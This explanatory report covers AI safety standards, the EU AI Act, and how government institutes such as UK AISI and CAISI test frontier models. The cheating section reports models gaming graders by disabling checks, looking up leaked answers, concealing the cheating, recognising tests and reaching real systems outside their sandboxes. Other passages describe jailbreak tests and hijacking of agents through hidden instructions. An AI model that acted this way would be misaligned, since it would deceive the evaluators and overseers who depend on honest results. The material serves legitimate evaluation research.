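# Voluntary guidance and enforceable standards for AI safety

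## What a safety standard is and what makes it binding

Since 2023, governments that want AI developers to take precautions have mostly taken one of two approaches. Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, develop testing methods and publish their findings. They usually cannot compel or punish companies. The European Union has passed the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which places duties on companies, allows fines, and relies on separate standards and codes for the technical detail. People call the output of both systems "standards", which causes confusion because nearly all standards are legally optional, including the ones that European committees are now writing to support the AI Act.

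### Six kinds of expectation

A *technical standard* is a specification that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated use, such as a measurement method or a list of what a risk-management process must contain. The European Union's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Committees of experts write standards at international bodies such as ISO and IEC, and at the European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A *harmonised standard* is one that a European body adopts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law.

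*Guidance* is advice on good practice, which an agency can publish on its own authority. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's promise, often made at a government's prompting. A *code of practice* under the AI Act is a voluntary document that providers (roughly, the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market) can use to show they meet their legal duties. A *legal requirement* is a rule set by law, and a public authority can act against whoever breaks it.

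| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Expert committees at a standards body | Nobody, unless a customer, a certifier or a law calls for a check | Nothing by itself; in the EU, sometimes the loss of a legal advantage |
| Guidance | Usually a government agency, often after public comment | Usually nobody | Nothing directly |
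| Evaluation | Whoever runs the test: the developer, an institute or a contractor | The tester; outsiders often cannot verify the result | No penalty for a bad result, unless a law or contract attaches one |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes with a government | The company, and any outsider it lets in | Criticism and worse relations with government |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | The Commission's AI Office, for companies that sign | The company must show compliance some other way |
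| Legal requirement | Legislators | Regulators and other public authorities | Orders to correct the fault, and fines |

Fines under the AI Act can reach 7% of global turnover, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), although the maximum for most breaches is lower.

### One requirement, followed through the forms

The demand that somebody test an AI model before its release has appeared in all six forms. In Britain it began as a voluntary commitment in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, confirmed a deal for the country's new institute to test models before release, as Landi reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says* (2023). Testing was still voluntary in August 2026. By then the institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was getting early access to the main models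 of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the arrangement and declined to rule out a law. In the United States, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed similar agreements with the government's testing centre, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. The institutes use their access to evaluate the models.

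Guidance describes how to test AI models without requiring anyone to do so. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a document on evaluating "uplift", the usual term for the extra ability a person gains from an AI model's help. The draft is open for public comment until February 2027, and developers may adopt, adapt or ignore the final version.

The demand becomes law in Article 9 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026. It covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act subjects to detailed requirements because of their use or their role in a regulated product. Before putting such a system on the market, providers must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", such as an acceptable error rate, that they have set in advance. Article 9 contains no numbers, and harmonised standards are meant to fill only part of that gap. The Joint Research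 Centre, the Commission's research service, doubted in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that any standard could prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expected standards to set out how a provider must choose its metrics and justify the choice.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article sets no deadline for the evaluation. A code of practice supplies the practical details.

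So the same few words can describe quite different arrangements. In Britain an outside body examines the model but cannot stop its release. Under Article 9 the company may do the testing itself, but once the rules apply it may not lawfully sell a system that fails the Act's requirements. eWeek pointed out that a British law would also have to settle whether "the model" being tested means the bare model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access, which can do far more damage.

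### Legal status and practical force

A document's legal status is a poor guide to how easily a company can ignore it. A hospital buying software can write a standard into the contract, and a supplier that departs from the standard is then in breach. Public buyers can do the same on a larger scale. The European Union's directive on public procurement allows the technical specifications in a public contract to cover test methods and procedures for assessing conformity, so a firm that wants the government's business may have to meet a standard that no law imposes on it. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care can also treat a well-known standard as evidence of what reasonable care involved.

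A statute is the most direct way to give a standard legal force. For example, the EU AI Act treats sorting job applications as a high-risk use, and will require a company that sells software for it to use data of high enough quality to minimise discriminatory results. If the Commission has cited a harmonised standard on data quality in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, a company that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity" under *Article 40* of the Act. This means the authorities must presume that the software meets whichever requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's answers on standardisation explain that public authorities must then prove otherwise. The company may legally ignore the standard and devise its own method, but then it must show that the method meets the requirements. Most firms will probably follow the standard, and many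 will feel that they had little choice.

Only some standards carry this presumption. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not, because the Commission found that its aims and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission has asked for a new European standard instead. The Joint Research Centre noted that documents that contain only recommendations cannot carry the presumption either, because they set no requirement for a product to meet.

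Codes of practice have weaker legal backing than harmonised standards, because signing one brings no presumption of conformity. But under Article 55, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

A binding rule can also have little effect for years. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for job-application software will apply only from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them in the summer of 2026 through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards in its recitals as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks.

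The British institute, UK AISI, has no legal powers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings within six days, and security experts cited them widely. The findings influenced what people knew about the model, but Anthropic had already decided to withhold it.

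### The institutes and the AI Act

Britain and the United States both launched AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea were among the countries that followed. The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave two main reasons for a public testing body. First, developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and outsiders could not verify the results of tests run inside the companies. Second, some tests require secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only governments hold. Under the same document, the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or bear responsibility for decisions to release a model.

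The American institute is part of NIST. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its web page now uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements with developers and by helping industry write voluntary standards. Its listed tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which could easily include the AI Act.

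Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* surveyed the first wave of institutes and found that they generally lacked regulatory authority, except for the EU's AI Office, which has a safety unit much like an institute but also enforces the AI Act. Some critics want Britain to move toward enforcement too. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, praised UK AISI's technical ability but objected that it depended on companies' cooperation and had no link to regulatory action. The group called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

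The AI Act follows a pattern that the EU has used for product laws since 1985. Legislators state "essential requirements" in general terms and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman has described. What is required depends on what the AI system is for, and the European Commission sorts systems into four levels of risk:

- **Prohibited practices.** There are nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.
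- **High-risk systems.** These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates credit, and AI safety components in products, for example in robot-assisted surgery. Before sale, providers will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and documentation, and provide for human oversight. The rules for sensitive uses apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.
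- **Transparency-only uses.** People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label.
- **Everything else.** Spam filters, AI in video games and the great majority of systems now in use face no new rules.

General-purpose models have separate rules because they have no single use by which to classify them. All providers of these models have duties on transparency and copyright. Heavier duties, including those in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold the European Commission is reviewing. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer is responsible for the model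 and the firm is responsible for the tool.

### Different subjects

The institutes and the harmonised standards mostly cover different subjects. The institutes concentrate on severe risks from the newest and most capable models. CAISI's page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's recent work includes a September 2026 study of how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. There is some overlap, since the UK institute's founding document also included plans to evaluate bias and other effects on society.

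The harmonised standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, and they are meant to protect people such as job applicants and patients. Article 40 would also allow harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Joint Research Centre noted that the Commission's request left out the duties specific to those models. UK AISI spent six days on a report about a single model, Mythos, while European committees have spent years drafting general rules for thousands of products, with legal consequences attached, so the difference in time does not show that one system is simply faster.

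The closest European counterpart to the institutes' work is the set of rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These rules cover many of the same companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and much the same dangers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from these companies, evaluate their models itself, order corrections and impose fines.

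## How government institutes test models and develop evaluation methods

UK AISI and CAISI lack the AI Office's power to demand access to a model, so they either agree terms with its developer or wait until the public can use it. The terms determine which version they can test and how early.

### Getting access

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing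 can happen in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

The institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, according to NIST. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) follows the order through the space agency NASA. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, as reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*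 (Terrill, 2026). The newest drafts replace "AI" with "SI". The institute's current tasks also go well beyond safety. NIST lists comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, it and CAISI began working with Microsoft on the same day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says both agreements cover tests of the company's most advanced models and their safeguards. UK AISI says developers trust it enough to let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

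An institute does not need a developer's agreement to test a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are published, because anyone can download and run it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Closed models are therefore the hard case when their developers will not cooperate.

### Choosing a risk and building the tasks

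"Cyber risk" is too vague to test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide written jointly by institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators first define exactly which ability they want to measure and then find tasks that measure it. ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures one ability narrow enough to score, which is turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. For each of the 41 flaws, it can earn up to 16 "flags" for results that range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of flags it earns.

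CAISI built other tests itself. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles, in which the model must find a hidden string of text. In PortBench, the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. Developers cannot have trained a model on PortBench's answers because the test is secret, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair. The UK AI Security Institute uses hacking puzzles too, and also simulates whole networks that a model must attack in many steps. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulations.

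Safeguards need separate tests. For cyber misuse, CAISI gives a model 30 plainly malicious requests, then repeats them with the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

### Running the model

For most of these tasks the model works as an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a command line, until it finishes or reaches a set limit. CAISI uses a standard agent from Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI released publicly in 2024. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports limits of one million "weighted tokens" for each hacking puzzle and 300 messages for each ExploitBench task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The weighted total counts each token the model writes as one and each token it reads as a small fraction of one.

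A test score means little without the settings used to produce it, such as the budget and the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the budget cap changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast the field seemed to be moving. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and CAISI attributes this to differences in instructions, agent software and budget.

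CAISI changes the safeguard settings depending on what it is measuring. It tested the capabilities of three American models with their outer filters switched off, but when it measured how well models resist misuse, it tested the American ones as the public gets them. Before testing GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that its setup was not weakening the model's performance.

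### From scores to published findings

A program can check whether a model found the hidden string. Free-text answers are harder to grade, and institutes often use another language model to grade them. The International Network advises comparing a sample of these grades with human judgements.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score |
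| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32, estimated from a subset |
| PortBench (secret) | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |

To combine such percentages into one measure, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

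p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, gives 1,260 points to GPT-5.5 and 800 to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A single score hides how a model's ability varies across types of task. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks.

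CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In the table, both Chinese models trail GPT-5.5 by only four to seven points on SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond, but by more than 30 on PortBench and CTF-Archive. Training on leaked answers may have raised some scores on public tests, but this cannot fully explain the pattern, because CTF-Archive is also public. Harder tests also leave more room for models' scores to differ.

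CAISI says it fixed its set of tests beforehand and did not pick them by their results. That rules out one kind of bias, but the people who chose the tests work for an agency with a mandate to promote American technology. The UK AI Security Institute offers a partial check, covering only cyber tasks. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

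A developer that has signed an agreement can use the findings to fix its model, and NIST hopes this will lead to "voluntary product improvements". The public sees much less of the findings. Since its 2025 renaming, CAISI has published assessments mostly of Chinese models, while UK AISI has reported on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Americans may therefore learn more about American companies' models from the British government than from their own.

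Institutes can also publish assessments weeks after a model's release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on 16 June 2026, CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but on ten ExploitBench tasks, which were not openly malicious, it never refused to help build an attack.

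### What makes a result trustworthy

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on how to run benchmarks that software administers and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, at companies that use AI, and at outside testers. It follows the order of the work:

1. **Objectives and benchmarks.** Evaluators state what they want to learn, then choose a benchmark that measures it.
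2. **Running the test.** They design a procedure that allows fair comparison between models, resembles real use, keeps costs under control and brings out the performance they want to measure. They record the settings, track the results and look for bugs.
3. **Analysis and reporting.** They calculate the uncertainty, share details of the test, and claim no more than the results support.

Under the third heading, a properly qualified claim would be "GLM-5.2 solved 39% of these puzzles within a budget of one million tokens" rather than "GLM-5.2 can hack".

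The international guide builds on the draft and adds a precaution for choosing prompts and settings. Evaluators usually try several to get a model's best performance. If they do this on the tasks used for the final score, they may only find settings that happen to suit those tasks. The guide suggests experimenting by hand on two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the rest, and keeping the remainder unseen until the end.

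Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft puts too much weight on average accuracy. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same tasks, which its users could learn to avoid, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and reports that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Their argument holds for a hospital choosing software, but unreliability offers limited reassurance to an institute looking for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can try again.

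### How much uncertainty a score carries

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error, which measures how far the score would typically stray by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 50% to 70%. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points and the interval runs from 55% to 65%. Halving the width takes four times as many tasks. For CAISI's hacking puzzles, a success rate of 39.3% on 285 tasks gives a standard error of 2.9 points, which matches the table.

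The formula assumes that tasks are independent, and often they are not. If the 100 tasks are 20 problems in five versions each, and a model that solves one version always solves the other four, the test provides only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and the interval widens to about 39% to 81%. The correlation is usually weaker than that. For groups of *m* tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, statisticians divide the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent tasks. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 100 tasks are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the interval is 43% to 77%.

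Evaluators often don't specify which questions an accuracy score is meant to cover. NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all the similar questions that someone could have asked. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. One model can therefore clearly outperform another on a benchmark even when the evidence that it is better in general is weak.

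ExploitBench shows why the distinction matters. Its margin of error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2 looks very precise for a test with 41 flaws, especially as the 16 flags for each flaw are surely related, because a model that cannot crash the program will not take control of it. The margin may be fair for those 41 flaws, but it should probably be much wider for browser flaws in general.

Repeating the same tasks averages out a model's luck on each question, but five runs of 100 tasks provide less information than one run of 500 different tasks. AI 800-3 recommends considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, which is related to the examination method above. It estimates each question's difficulty and separates the two sources of variation. AI 800-3 applies it to results from 22 language models. According to NIST's *New Report*, models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables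 and a set of logic questions, but their answers to any one logic question were less consistent. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The institutes do not yet report uncertainty in the same way. The error bars on CAISI's benchmark charts for GLM-5.2 show one standard error. Those in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, show 95% intervals, which would be about twice as long for the same data. CAISI also lists GPT-5.5's perfect score on 30 mathematics problems as 100.0 ± 0.0, although zero failures in 30 independent problems would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

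### Cheating, test recognition and lack of time

Models can pass tests by cheating, and using larger samples does not fix this. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test transcripts for cheating and found two main kinds. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer, for example by looking up a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle. In "grader gaming", it exploits the scoring, for example by disabling the checks that its code was supposed to pass. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacking known software flaws, the model succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs, mostly by crashing a server with a flood of traffic or similar brute force. On two other benchmarks, the figure was 0.3% or less.

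UK AISI later found attempts to cheat in all five models it checked, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate is about three times CAISI's worst case, but the two institutes counted different things. UK AISI counted attempts to break the rules, successful or not, while CAISI counted successes that undermined the measurement, whether or not a rule forbade them. The difference between the rates therefore doesn't measure a rise in cheating.

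Detecting cheating by models takes a lot of work. NIST warns that spot checks can miss rare cases and recommends using AI tools to search the transcripts. Asking the model does not work well. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them, though this is hard to confirm.

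NIST's *Background* reports that performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked models from accessing Hugging Face, where many benchmark answers are available.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this, but notes that a model can recognise a test without saying so, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that. Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put an AI agent in a sealed test environment that it had taken steps to disguise, but the agent still worked out the institute's name, part of its research history and the identity of a human operator. Such recognition may do little harm to a test of hacking skill, but it is much more serious in a test of whether a model behaves well unobserved.

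Checking for cheating slows evaluations, and UK AISI fears that faster model releases will leave outside testers too little time to do it properly. Testers can also lack the access they need, even when developers cooperate. UK AISI could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of part of its cheating study. In 2026, models under test also reached real systems outside their test environments, including during one of UK AISI's own exercises. These incidents are good evidence that testing itself needs safety standards.

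### Other institutes and joint tests

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. On 30 October 2026 it published a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Singapore has produced resources for testers, including the Moonshot software and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. South Korea hosted an international meeting on evaluation methods in July 2026. Germany, whose institute is new, agreed in June 2026 to work with Britain on the safety of advanced AI.

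Much of the cooperation takes place through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a joint exercise that UK AISI reported in July 2025, participants worked on methods for testing agents, using tasks that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Exercises like this can reveal choices that a single institute would make without noticing, such as how to translate a task or when to count it as solved.

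The members then met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground on simpler tests. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a preliminary consensus. The July 2026 guide grew out of this work, but it covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out the tests that bear most directly on severe risks: attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also refers readers elsewhere for most of the detail on agents. CAISI has begun to fill one of these gaps with the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

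In 2024, Britain and the United States jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026, they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

### When a developer refuses or ignores the result

If a developer refuses early access, an institute can still test the public version after release, like any other customer. The model's filters will be on, so the results may understate what the model could do without them. If a developer accepts the test but ignores the findings, the institute can tell the rest of the government, or publish them if the agreement allows it. It cannot order a correction, delay the release or impose a fine.

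With open-weight models, even a quick, accurate warning may come too late. In July 2026 CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build cyberattacks. Z.ai had no duty to respond, and it released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the new model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but CAISI's assessment on 17 September also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber ability. By then the model's weights were public, and no institute can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

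## How test methods become guidance and international standards

CAISI and UK AISI can test only a small share of AI models themselves, but other testers can adopt their methods. A method may spread first as free software, then as government guidance, and eventually as an international standard. Each step usually takes longer than the last because more people have to agree.

CAISI's work on "agent hijacking" is still near the start of this route. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. To measure the risk, CAISI built an imitation of Google Workspace, Google's email and office software, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It described its first experiments in January 2025 and publicly released its improved testing code. In March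 2026, NIST still listed guidelines on agent security as "upcoming".

### From draft to final text at NIST

NIST often starts by collecting views at a workshop or through a *request for information*, a published list of questions that anyone can answer. Staff then write a draft, collect public comments and revise it, sometimes producing a second draft. They publish the final text without a vote by anyone outside the agency.

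NIST released its draft guidance on running benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took public comments until 31 March. It asked, among other things, which practices were well established, which were only emerging, and when other kinds of test would be more useful. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. None is on its list of the centre's news, though that list may be incomplete.

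The July 2026 guide from the institutes' international network, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (hosted by Singapore AISI, 2026), refers readers to the draft of AI 800-2 for more detail on testing agents. The draft is therefore already a reference for testers in other countries, though NIST may still change it.

CAISI does not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, though it warns that they may be subject to public disclosure. If they stay private, readers of the final version will struggle to tell whose objections changed it. NIST has released comments on other documents, including earlier drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework.

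A workshop does not always lead straight to guidance. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a workshop on handling AI incidents, meaning attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report published that November, mainly identifies work still to do, including an update to NIST's existing guidelines on responding to cyberattacks.

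### What NIST found about monitoring after release

The same thing happened with monitoring, which matters because no laboratory test can reproduce everything that users will do with a system. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds, according to whether the aim is to check that a system:

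- still works as intended
- provides a consistent service
- is clear and useful to the people using it
- resists attack and misuse
- complies with laws and other rules
- has good or bad effects on a large scale

For all six, the experts lacked guidelines or standards they trusted. They were often unsure what to measure. Developers may not know how people use their models unless the companies that build products on those models share that information. Each public database of AI incidents also has its own criteria for what to include. Monitoring can also invade users' privacy.

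Better guidance would help with some of this, but probably not all. What to monitor depends heavily on what a system is for, and one participant complained that metrics varied too much between uses for anyone to build common tools. Rao and colleagues also noticed a mismatch between research and practice. Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop discussions, while participants talked more about how people interact with AI. Researchers may have neglected that topic.

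The report appeared ten months after the last workshop, and four of its eight authors had left NIST by then. It records problems and open questions and leaves the guidance for later.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's main document on managing AI risk is broad, voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, although some state laws now refer to it. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST released it in January 2023 after a request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that American organisations rely on NIST's documents partly because the country has no general federal law on AI.

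The framework divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company that sells software for sorting job applications decides to follow it. Under *govern*, the company makes its executives responsible for decisions about risk, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them safely. Under *map*, it writes down what the software is for, whom it could harm, which laws apply and which components come from other firms. It then decides whether to go ahead.

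Under *measure*, the company chooses metrics, starting with the most serious risks. It might compare how often the software rejects equally qualified men and women, in conditions close to real use. Experts who did not build the software help assess it, and the company records any risk it cannot measure. Under *manage*, the company acts on the results, perhaps by adjusting the software or withdrawing it.

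The framework sets no limit on the gap in rejection rates. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's "risk tolerance", but each organisation sets its own. Two companies could get identical test results, make opposite decisions, and both truthfully claim to have followed the framework. An auditor could check that a company had set a tolerance and kept records, but could not use the framework to show that the tolerance was too generous. NIST also says that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose only some of them.

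The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The current text has a category on workforce diversity and inclusion, and an item on the environmental impact of training models that may also need rewriting. NIST was still working on the revision in June 2026. A government can redirect voluntary guidance without going through the legislature, but the agency still has to rewrite the text.

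In the meantime, NIST adds "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular technology or industry. It published one on generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

### The international route

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), SC 42 had 39 participating countries and 26 observers in August 2024. It had published 31 standards and was working on another 35. Each country sends a delegation from one national body, usually its general standards organisation, and all delegations have an equal vote. An AI safety institute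 has no vote of its own, but it can advise its country's delegation or try to get one of its experts nominated to a working group.

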